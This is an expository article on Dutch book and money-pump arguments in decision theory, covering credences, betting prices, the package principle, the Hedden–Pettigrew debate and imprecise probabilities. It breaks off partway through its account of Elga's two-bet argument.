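# Can an agent escape Dutch books by giving up complete preferences, unbounded utility or the sure-thing principle?

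## What are Dutch books and money pumps?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use both in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to argue that beliefs or preferences are flawed if they leave an agent open to such a loss. They have argued this way for the laws of probability as rules for belief, and for the axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

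These arguments make assumptions about how an agent values bets, and an agent that gives up one of them may avoid being exploited. Three ways of doing this have defenders. The agent can leave some pairs of options unranked, put limits on how good or bad anything can be, or reject the sure-thing principle, a rule about choice under uncertainty that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed. Whether any of these works depends on the details of the exploitation, starting with the price of a bet.

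### Credences, prices and utilities

Beliefs come in degrees. For example, someone might be 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% confident that they will win the lottery (Pettigrew 2020, *Dutch Book Arguments*). Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1.

Dutch book arguments use betting prices to connect credences to behaviour. In Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* (which shares its title with Pettigrew's book), an agent has credence p in a proposition exactly when it values a bet on that proposition at p × S dollars, where the bet pays S dollars if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence 1/2 in heads values a one-dollar bet on heads at 50 cents. This price is both the most the agent would pay for the bet and the least it would accept to sell it.

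Using the same price for buying and selling gives a person a reason to state it honestly. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, imagines a psychologist who wants to measure a man's belief in some event. The man names a price for a bet on the event, and the psychologist then decides whether the man will buy or sell the bet at that price. If the man knew he would be buying, he would quote a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Since he knows neither, his best course is to quote what he thinks the bet is worth. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used to have his students post prices of this kind on football matches.

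Money is only a rough measure of what people care about, so decision theorists speak of utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option X is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose an agent values every cent equally and has a credence of 0.6 in rain. If it pays 40 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if it rains, it gains 60 cents if it rains and loses 40 cents if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40, or 20 cents, so the agent should buy the bet. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks options by their expected utility.

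A dominated strategy is a plan that does worse than some available alternative in every possible state of the world, so it is a bad choice however likely each state is. Paying $12 for an umbrella that the next stall sells for $10 leaves the buyer $2 worse off whether or not it rains.

### A Dutch book made of two bets

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker offers two bets, one on rain and one on no rain. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. These prices match the agent's credences, so the agent finds both bets acceptable and buys them.

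| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Bet on no rain | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Both bets | −20 cents | −20 cents |

The agent has paid $1.20 for two bets that will together return exactly one dollar. Buying nothing would have been better whether or not it rains, so the purchase is a dominated strategy. An agent whose credences are too low can lose money by selling bets. If it had credence 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, it would sell each bet for 40 cents, collect 80 cents, and then owe a dollar in either case.

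In a Dutch book, the agent's loss does not depend on how things turn out, and the agent could have worked it out beforehand from its own prices. The bookmaker does not have to know anything about the weather. Hájek observes that the bookmaker need not even know the agent's prices or mean any harm, since a "bumbling idiot" could sell the two tickets by accident. By contrast, someone who knew that tomorrow would be dry could take money from almost anybody by selling bets on rain, but the buyers would have won had it rained.

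Nobody is sure where the name "Dutch book" comes from. One explanation is that it refers to the shrewdness of Dutch merchants and actuaries in the seventeenth century, but Hájek considers this speculative. The expression was in print by 1955, when Lehman attributed it to bookmakers.

### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The agent in the rain example breaks a law of probability, and any agent that does so can be Dutch booked. For a finite set of propositions there are three laws. No probability is negative. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities (finite additivity). The agent above gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, so it can satisfy additivity only by giving a tautology probability 1.2, which breaks the second law.

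By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting prices violate any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The proof gives a recipe for constructing such bets for each law, and both Hájek and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* set out the recipes.

If the agent prices a bet at minus 10 cents, it would pay someone 10 cents to take the bet. The bet's payout is never negative, so the agent loses at least 10 cents. If the agent prices a one-dollar bet on a tautology at 90 cents, it would sell the bet for 90 cents and certainly have to pay out a dollar. If it prices that bet above a dollar, it would buy the bet and lose the excess.

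A Dutch book against an agent whose credences violate additivity takes three bets. Suppose the Reds and the Blues are two of several teams in a tournament that only one can win, and the agent has credence 0.3 that the Reds will win, 0.3 that the Blues will win, and 0.7 that one or the other will. It buys the bet on "Reds or Blues" for 70 cents and sells the two single bets for 30 cents each, so it has lost 10 cents before the first match. The result of the tournament doesn't affect this loss. If either team wins, the agent collects a dollar on the bet it bought and pays a dollar on one it sold. If a third team wins, no money moves. An agent whose price for the combined bet is too low instead of too high makes the same three trades with buying and selling reversed.

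The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the laws of probability, because agents that obey them might be just as exposed to Dutch books. Hájek compares this with the fact that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, which is no reason to obey them because everyone who obeys them will die too. The argument also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955: if betting prices obey the laws of probability, no Dutch book exists at those prices.

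The proof starts from the fact that, at the agent's own prices, every bet has an expected gain of zero. Expected gains add up, so any finite collection of these bets also has an expected gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no finite collection can do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kemeny and Lehman restricted the bookmaker to finitely many bets, and the converse theorem does not rule out a sure loss from an infinite series of them.

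The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was published in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and was the first to publish, in 1930. According to Gillies, Ramsey did not know of de Finetti's work, and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's paper only in the late 1930s or later. De Finetti called prices that admit no Dutch book coherent, and Gillies uses the name "Ramsey–De Finetti theorem" for the result that betting prices are coherent if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability.

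### Why the loss matters

The Dutch book argument is weak as a warning about swindlers, because hardly anyone meets a bookmaker of this sort and anyone who does can decline to bet. Incoherence also doesn't always cost money. If the bookmaker in the rain example bought the two tickets at 60 cents each instead of selling them, the agent would take in $1.20, pay out a dollar and be sure of a 20-cent profit. Hájek has called this reverse case a Czech book.

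The philosopher David Lewis, who used a Dutch book to defend a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, argued that an agent open to a Dutch book is irrational because the agent holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He thought this was irrational even if the agent never loses money, and he agreed that there are few swindlers and that one can refuse to deal with them. Ramsey had already suggested something similar. He wrote that if a person's beliefs broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", and he called this absurd. Only then did he mention a cunning bettor who could exploit such a person.

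Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time and letting both guide choice. A bettor can exploit this by selling the agent that thing at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one. In the rain example, the agent values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it comes as a banknote, but at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets, one of which must win. (The second figure assumes that two bets are worth the sum of their separate prices, which philosophers call the package principle.) Armendt treats the betting story as a dramatic illustration of the flaw, so the flaw remains even if no such bettors exist. Armendt also allows that the flaw may be minor, and that a large enough reward for being inconsistent could outweigh it.

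This reading suits additivity, where one prospect appears under two descriptions, better than it suits the law about tautologies and other necessary truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is not certain the theorem is true. That person would accept less than a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if the theorem is true, and so would be bound to lose money, but need not have assigned two different values to the same thing. The person seems to lack mathematical knowledge, which is a milder failing.

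### The simplest money pump

Dutch books exploit an agent's beliefs, while money pumps exploit its preferences. The oldest target of money pumps is a preference that runs in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955, in the office of a corrupt dean. A newly hired academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay between those two is large.

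The dean lets her pay $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. She makes each trade because she prefers the contract she gets to the one she gives up. At the end she holds the contract she started with and has $60 less, and the dean can offer her C again.

For this to work, she must be willing to pay something for each improvement. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, however small, and would therefore still prefer a slightly worse version of it to the other. A souring of an option is the same option made slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and unchanged in all others, and a sweetening is the same option made slightly better. For example, contract A minus $20, written A−, is a souring of A.

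In the story so far, the dean knows what offers are coming and the academic does not, so the academic's loss doesn't prove irrationality. Losing money to someone who knows more can be bad luck, as when a person sells a field the day before the newspapers report oil under it. A money-pump argument has force only if the agent knows the whole series of offers from the start and still loses money.

Suppose the dean announces the schedule: a free exchange of A for C, then a free exchange of C for B, and finally an exchange of B for A at a price of $20. If she refuses any offer, the dealing ends. She can now use backward induction, which means predicting her own later choices, starting with the last, and choosing in light of those predictions. At the last offer she would hold B, and she would pay because she prefers A− to B. At the second offer, accepting B would therefore leave her with A−, while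 refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, and so presumably to A− as well, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with C and keeping A. She takes C, refuses the next exchange, and pays nothing.

Foresight protects her from this version of the pump, but the dean can still exploit her circular preferences by changing the order of the offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, she again begins with A, and the dean first offers to let her pay $20 to keep A and end the dealing. If she declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if she declines that too, C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. Using backward induction, she starts with the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. This makes the first offer a choice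 between A− and B, and she pays the $20, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson prefers this design to one in which the dean repeats offers that the agent has refused. Repeated offers also exploit an agent who looks ahead, but only if she would still trust her own rationality after making an irrational choice, and it is hard to see why she should. The Upfront Money Pump does not need that assumption, because the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the dealing. Her first move, paying, is sensible given what she would do later, and Gustafsson objects instead to the cyclic preferences that make it so.

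Working backwards in this way also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still be reached from there. At the third offer, for instance, the academic compares C with A and ignores the contracts she has already turned down. A resolute agent would not reason this way, because it carries out a plan it adopted earlier even where it would otherwise choose differently.

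### The axioms at stake

Few people defend circular preferences, but the axioms from which expected utility theory follows are more contested. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, there are four of these axioms.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat near her mother and a flat by the sea. After long thought, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. A sign that she doesn't find them equally good is that taking $10 off the rent of one would not make her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, and she has what is called a preferential gap between the two flats.

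Transitivity is the axiom that if an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The academic's circular preferences over the contracts violate this axiom.

Independence applies to lotteries with given probabilities. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option not reverse the preference between them. If an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.

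Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability is small enough to offset them. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y if X is likely enough, and worse than Y if Z is likely enough.

Gustafsson holds that money pumps can show that rationality requires the first three of these. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

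Savage's sure-thing principle applies the idea behind independence to events rather than given probabilities. It says that a preference between two options should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. It follows that if an agent prefers one option to another given each of finitely many possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, then it prefers that option overall. For example, someone who would rather take the train than drive if it snows, and also if it doesn't, should prefer the train without knowing whether it will snow.

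## What does a Dutch book argument assume about the agent?

The Dutch book theorem is about betting prices. To conclude from it that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, one has to add several claims about the agent and the bets. Written out in full, the argument is as follows:

1. For every proposition, the agent has one exact price at which it will either buy or sell a bet, and that price is its credence multiplied by the stake.
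2. The agent values money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the one before.
3. Bets that are acceptable to the agent one by one are also acceptable together (the package principle).
4. The bookmaker may offer any finite number of bets, but not infinitely many.
5. If the agent's prices break the laws of probability, some finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss (the Dutch book theorem).
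6. Credences that make a guaranteed loss acceptable are irrational.

Line 5 is a theorem, and Armendt's idea of a divided mind is one defence of line 6. Most of the problems are in the first three lines.

### One exact price

For a bet that pays £100 if it rains, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain must buy below £60, must refuse above £60, and may do either at exactly £60. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this rule Ramsey's Thesis. It also covers selling, because selling a bet amounts to buying one with a negative stake.

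An agent can have such a price for every bet only if its preferences between bets and sums of money are complete. Someone who would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket but would not sell it for less than 70 cents has no such price for it.

Even an agent with complete preferences may have reasons to depart from the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selling a bet can be worth more than buying it at the same price, because the seller gets the money now and pays out later, if at all. A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. In an example from the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone is almost certain that they will buy no bets today. They should not pay 90 pence for a one-pound bet that they will buy none, because buying it would make them lose.

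The argument also needs a link between credence and price, but it is unclear what kind. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* rejects several candidates. The link can't hold by definition, since a credence also shows in hopes, plans and feelings, and someone could have all of these without the betting behaviour. If credences only make the matching bets very likely, the agent may still be very unlikely to make the full set of bets that guarantees a loss. Imagine 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true, and an agent with credence 1/1,001 in each. If each credence independently has a 99% chance of producing the matching bet, the agent will make all 1,000 bets less than once in 20,000 tries. Finally, if the link is that rationality requires the agent to bet in line with its credences, the argument undermines itself, because an agent with irrational credences ought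 to correct them before betting on anything.

The last of these objections seems answerable. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, says that credences license an action when the action would be permissible if those credences were rational. This definition lets us ask what an agent's credences license without implying that the agent should act on them.

### Linear utility

Most people value an extra thousand pounds less the more money they already have. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that doubling one's wealth always brings the same gain in utility. Suppose someone who owns £1 has credence 1/2 in rain and can pay 40 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it rains. The bet has an expected profit of 10 pence. But on Bernoulli's proposal, buying it has an expected utility of 0.5 × log(1.60) + 0.5 × log(0.60),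 or about −0.02, while keeping the pound has a utility of log(1) = 0. This person should therefore refuse the bet, although Ramsey's Thesis requires them to pay anything up to 50 pence for it.

De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, because most people's utility is close to linear in money over a few dollars. Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with bets this small. One can also imagine bets whose stakes are units of utility instead of money.

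A third remedy is to imagine what the philosopher David Christensen calls a "simple agent", someone who has the same beliefs as the original agent but cares only about money and values it linearly. On this reasoning, if a bookmaker can exploit the simple agent, the fault must lie in its beliefs, which the original agent shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the bets exploit the simple agent's beliefs and preferences together, so the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences.

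### Why acceptable bets add up

With linear utility, the package principle follows from expected utility theory. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let X(s) and Y(s) be what the agent gains or loses on two bets in that state, after paying for them. If each dollar adds b units of utility, then taking X alone changes the agent's expected utility by Σ p(s) × b × X(s), and taking Y alone changes it by Σ p(s) × b × Y(s). Taking both changes it by

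Σ p(s) × b × [X(s) + Y(s)] = Σ p(s) × b × X(s) + Σ p(s) × b × Y(s)

The agent finds each bet acceptable, so neither term on the right is negative. Their sum can't be negative either, so the agent should accept the pair. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of bets.

If utility is not linear, the left-hand side is wrong, because the utility of winning two amounts together is no longer the sum of their separate utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He would take either of two bets that risk two dollars for the chance to buy a newspaper, but he wouldn't take both, since he might lose everything and have to walk home. His refusal is sensible. Armendt finds objections to the package principle in work by the philosophers Henry Kyburg (1978) and Frederic Schick (1986).

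The derivation also relies on the sure-thing principle. In the sum above, each state contributes its own term, whatever happens in the other states. Rank-dependent theories, such as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, instead let an outcome's weight depend on how it compares with the other possible outcomes. Suppose someone thinks rain is 50% likely but gives extra weight to the worse result of any gamble. They might sell a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains for 46 cents, and a ticket that pays one dollar if it doesn't for the same price. But the two tickets together guarantee a dollar, so someone who held both would be foolish to sell the pair for 92 cents. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) argue that such pricing can be reasonable when bets offset each other's risks. They would require prices to add up only for bets whose payoffs rise and fall together.

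In *Dutch Books and Infinity*, Weatherson (2005) compares bets to strawberries and cream, which some people value far more together than apart. Some critics of the laws of probability hold that even an agent with linear utility can value bets this way. The package principle holds only if these critics are wrong, so it needs its own defence.

The algebra also assumes one list of states with a fixed weight for each, which an agent that violates additivity doesn't have. For the agent in the Reds and Blues example, the value of a set of bets can depend on whether it counts "Reds or Blues" as one possibility or two. So the derivation shows that coherent agents with linear utility accept packages of bets, but it doesn't show that incoherent agents do.

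According to Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), de Finetti called the package principle "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk" and said that it is strictly false, because people are averse to risk. He thought it was close enough to the truth for his purposes, since his arguments need at most three bets at a time and the stakes can be small.

De Finetti did not think this defence covered infinitely many bets. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every whole number, and an agent has credence zero in each ticket. At the agent's odds, a bookmaker can take a free bet on every ticket, each paying a dollar if that ticket wins, and be sure to win a dollar. De Finetti still counted the agent as coherent, because no finite selection of those bets guarantees a loss. Howson reports that de Finetti thought using the infinite set against the agent simply assumed that rigidity holds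 in the infinite case.

### Hedden's objection

Hedden accepts linear utility and argues that the prices in line 1 are still wrong. An agent should choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and Hedden sees no reason to treat bets differently from other actions. Write c(A) for the agent's credence in A, and consider a bet that costs n dollars and pays one dollar if A is true. Its expected value is c(A) × (1 − n) − c(not-A) × n, which is zero when

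n = c(A) / [c(A) + c(not-A)]

This price equals c(A) only if the agent's credences in A and not-A add up to 1, a condition Hedden calls Negation Coherence. This condition follows from the laws of probability, so an argument for those laws can't assume it.

The objection applies to the simplest Dutch book. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain was supposed to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that returns $1 if it rains and one that returns $1 if it doesn't. By Hedden's formula, the agent's fair price for each ticket is 0.6/1.2, or 50 cents. At 60 cents, the ticket on rain has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60, or −12 cents, so the agent refuses it, and refuses the other ticket for the same reason. If the bookmaker lowers the price to 50 cents, the two tickets together cost $1 and return $1.

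Some incoherent agents are completely safe from Dutch books, but Hedden does not say that all of them are. The usual Dutch book works against an agent that satisfies Negation Coherence but violates the laws of probability in some other way, and agents with negative credences are always exploitable. For an example of a safe agent, suppose there are three possible worlds, w1, w2 and w3, and an agent has credence 0.9 that one of them is actual, 0.7 in w1, 0.8 in "w1 or w2", 0.8 in "w1 or w3", and zero in every proposition that excludes w1. These credences violate both additivity and the law that tautologies get credence 1. But any bet that loses money in w1 can win only if a proposition with zero credence is true, so the agent would refuse it. Since the agent accepts no bet that loses in w1, it can't accept a set of bets that loses in every world.

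Hedden rejects the reply that a credence is simply a fair betting price, so that the two can't differ, because this gives betting a special status among actions for no good reason. Violations of Negation Coherence also aren't always careless. Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, might have credences in a statement and its negation that add up to less than 1. Hedden concludes that anyone who wants to keep the Dutch book argument must accept Negation Coherence as a basic requirement of rationality, without an argument for it.

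### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew offers two ways to save the argument. One is to say that an incoherent agent may follow either Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility, and so may pay any price that either rule allows. Every incoherent agent may then accept the bets in the usual Dutch book, and credences that permit a sure loss are irrational. Pettigrew admits that this is not always plausible. If someone has credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation, then under Ramsey's Thesis they should pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition, risking £98 to gain £2 when they are equally confident of both results. Under expected utility they should pay at most £50, which seems more sensible.

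The other way accepts Hedden's rule and does without bets. Take Hedden's agent with the three worlds, and give it a choice between two options with these utilities:

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A is better than option B in every world, so B is dominated. But A has the same utility in w2 and w3, so the agent can treat them as one possibility and calculate A's expected utility as 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77, or 54.6. B has the same utility in w1 and w2, so the agent calculates 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75, or 59.2, and chooses B. Pettigrew argues that being safe from Dutch books doesn't help such an agent, because the problem with a Dutch book is that it is a dominated option.

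This result depends on how the agent groups the worlds. If it considered all three worlds separately, A would still come to 54.6 but B would come to only 51.8, so it would choose A. Hedden suggests that an agent's credences are irrational if they lead it to choose different actions depending on how it divides up the possibilities. This helps Pettigrew, so the two philosophers largely agree about additivity.

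They differ more on the law that tautologies have probability 1. Pettigrew proves that an agent always gives a dominating option the higher expected utility if and only if its credences are those of some coherent agent multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. An agent whose credences are all nine-tenths of a coherent agent's meets this condition. It also ranks every pair of options as the coherent agent does, so no comparison of expected utilities could reveal a fault.

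To close the gap, Pettigrew imagines two people, Dima and Esther, who both have credence zero that it will stay dry, but Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and Esther has 0.99. By Hedden's formula, both should pay anything up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain. Pettigrew finds it obvious that Dima may refuse to pay £99, and concludes that Ramsey's Thesis gives the right prices in such cases. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology and zero in its negation would then sell a £100 bet on the tautology for £90 and be sure to lose £10. The choice of Ramsey's Thesis over Hedden's formula rests on an intuition about one odd case, and is the weakest part of the reply.

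Pettigrew's argument from dominated options does not need the package principle, because the agent makes a single choice. But the argument still assumes that the agent can rank any two options and ranks them by expected utility.

### How the three escapes differ

Two of the three proposed escapes from Dutch books reject an assumption of the argument. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, it may have no exact price for a bet. If it rejects the sure-thing principle, the value of a bet can depend on what other bets the agent holds, and the package principle fails. Either change may block the argument, depending on how the agent then makes its choices.

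An agent can be immune to Dutch books and still hardly seem perfectly rational. Weatherson points out that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent that prefers one option to another only when the first dominates the second. Such an agent would have no preference between most of the options people actually face.

Bounding utility doesn't protect an agent from the ordinary Dutch book. The book takes only a few small bets, and an agent's utility can be close to linear over a few dollars even if there is a limit to how good its life could be. The agent that misprices the Reds and the Blues still loses its 10 cents if its utility is bounded.

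The reason to bound utility is that an agent with unbounded utility can be Dutch booked even if its credences are coherent. Weatherson reports a 1999 proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that a bookmaker can use an infinite series of bets to Dutch book any agent who has unbounded utility and thinks there are infinitely many ways the world might be. Weatherson concludes that being open to a Dutch book is not always a defect, since people who know as little as most of us do ought to leave infinitely many possibilities open. But one could also blame the unbounded utility. If an agent's utility is bounded above and below, and its probabilities add up even over infinitely many possibilities, McGee's construction no longer works. The agent can then keep all of expected utility theory, including completeness and the sure-thing principle.

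## Can an agent with no exact betting prices be Dutch-booked?

The standard Dutch book needs an agent that will buy or sell a bet at one exact price, and some beliefs seem too vague to set one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, so 54% confidence that the next object will be toothpaste is as hard to defend as 18% or 91%. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin to settle on a number.

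Many philosophers think the onlooker should have an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact credences that fit the evidence, and the whole committee represents one agent's beliefs. If the members' credences in rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, they will disagree about some bets on rain, and the agent may have no preference between taking such a bet and declining it.

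### Separate prices for buying and selling

A cautious agent trades only when every member of its committee finds the trade acceptable. If the members' credences in rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent buys a one-dollar bet on rain for 30 cents or less and sells one for 60 cents or more. At prices in between, it does nothing. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of such prices. As *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains, the theory describes an agent by the highest price at which it will buy each gamble and the lowest price at which it will sell it.

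The same committee has credences in no rain that run from 0.4 to 0.7, so the agent buys the bet on no rain for at most 40 cents and sells it for at least 70. These prices block the two-bet Dutch book. If the agent buys both bets, it pays at most 70 cents and collects a dollar. If it sells both, it collects at least $1.30 and pays out a dollar.

An agent with separate buying and selling prices can still be Dutch-booked. If its buying price for a ticket is above its selling price, it will buy the ticket and sell it back for less, as *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) points out. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a tournament has only three teams, and for each team an agent would buy a ticket that pays $1 if that team wins for 40 cents and sell one for 60 cents. Each pair of prices looks sensible, but the agent would pay $1.20 for tickets on all three teams and get back only $1.

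Walley's condition rules out both mistakes. An agent avoids sure loss if no finite combination of trades it accepts, at whatever stakes, loses money in every state. For finitely many states and bets, this is true exactly when at least one probability function p is compatible with all the agent's prices. Compatibility means that, for every bet X,

buying price of X ≤ expected payout of X under p ≤ selling price of X

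No probability function is compatible with the prices for the three teams, because it would have to give each team a probability of at least 0.4, and the three probabilities must add up to 1.

Under a compatible function, no trade the agent accepts has a negative expected gain, so no finite combination of those trades can lose money in every state. Exact prices avoid Dutch books for the same reason in Kemeny and Lehman's converse theorem.

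Avoiding sure loss is a fairly weak requirement. Suppose an agent would pay up to 30 cents for a bet on the Reds and 20 cents for a bet on the Blues, but only 40 cents for a bet on "Reds or Blues". No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from these prices. Yet the agent would pay 50 cents for the two separate bets, which together pay exactly what the combined bet pays. Walley calls prices coherent only if they also avoid this kind of inconsistency. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) cites his theorem that exact prices are coherent if and only if they avoid sure loss.

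### What a permissive rule allows

The cautious agent is safe because every member of its committee must approve a trade. Suppose instead that an agent may make any trade that at least one member finds acceptable. A member with credence 0.6 in rain would buy the ticket at 55 cents, and a member with credence 0.3 would sell it at 35. The agent may therefore buy the ticket for 55 cents and sell it back for 35. No member would accept both trades together, because they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

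Weatherson blames the step from "each trade is permissible" to "both trades are permissible". It may be fine to promise to go to a party, and fine to stay at home, but not to do both. Weatherson proposes that the agent judge each new bet together with the bets it has already accepted, and take the new bet only if at least one member gives the whole collection a positive expected value. After the purchase at 55 cents, a sale at 35 would complete a collection that loses 20 cents in every state. Every member would give that collection a negative expected value, so the agent must refuse the sale. The same rule blocks every finite Dutch book, since the last bet would always complete a collection to which no member gives a positive expected value.

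An infinite series of bets can still Dutch-book an agent who follows this rule. Weatherson describes an agent, Green, who is unsure of the value of a nonzero integer. Green first accepts a bet that wins $3 if the number is negative and loses $2 if it is positive. Then, for each positive integer n, Green accepts a bet that wins $1 if the number is n and loses $4 if it is −n. Green loses $1 overall whatever the number is. For example, if it is 5, Green loses $2 on the first bet and wins $1 on another, and if it is −5, Green wins $3 and loses $4.

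One member of Green's committee gives the negative numbers a total probability of 1/2 but gives each of them a probability of zero. That member therefore gives each $4 loss a probability of zero, and so supports every collection of bets that Green holds along the way. Weatherson treats the example as only tentative evidence that Green is incoherent, partly because an infinite series of bets can also Dutch-book agents with exact credences.

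### Must an agent take one side of every bet?

Some critics hold that even a cautious agent can be Dutch-booked. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) traces this claim to an assumption called Complementarity, which requires the agent to find one side of any bet, at any price, at least as good as the other. Bradley treats preferring a side as equivalent to accepting it.

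Bradley's example is an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. There may be no yellow marbles, or no blue ones, so an extremely cautious agent would pay nothing for a bet on yellow or for a bet on blue. If it refuses to pay 10 cents for a one-dollar bet on yellow, Complementarity requires it to take the other side, which amounts to paying 90 cents for a bet against yellow. It must likewise pay 90 cents for a bet against blue. It will also pay 60 cents for a bet against red, which has a 70% chance of winning.

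| | Red drawn | Blue drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against red, 60 cents | −60 cents | +40 cents | +40 cents |
| Bet against blue, 90 cents | +10 cents | −90 cents | +10 cents |
| Bet against yellow, 90 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents | −90 cents |
| All three | −40 cents | −40 cents | −40 cents |

Bradley objects that an agent can refuse to bet on yellow without being confident that yellow will lose. Someone who knows that 65 of the marbles are blue can infer that at most five are yellow, which is a good reason to bet against yellow. But an agent with no idea how many are yellow has very little evidence either way, and can reasonably refuse both sides. Without Complementarity, the agent never buys the two 90-cent tickets.

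A critic could insist that the agent take a side of the bet anyway. Bradley agrees that the agent would then have to obey the laws of probability or face a Dutch book, but denies that its choices would reveal its beliefs. If people could bet only at prices of zero or one dollar, they would have to bet as though they were certain about everything to avoid a Dutch book, but this would not show that they were certain.

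This answers the objection about sure losses, but the cautious agent also seems to pass up sure gains. Suppose someone offers it one-dollar tickets on yellow and blue for 10 cents each, and one on red for 30 cents. The three tickets cost 50 cents and return a dollar, but the agent would refuse the yellow and blue tickets if it considered them separately. Bradley replies that the agent would accept all three as a package, because the package makes a profit on every committee member's probabilities, but this reply does not cover offers that come one at a time.

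### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise credences uses two such offers. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately after the agent decides whether to take it, offers bet B.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at credence 0.1 | Expected gain at credence 0.8 |
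|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

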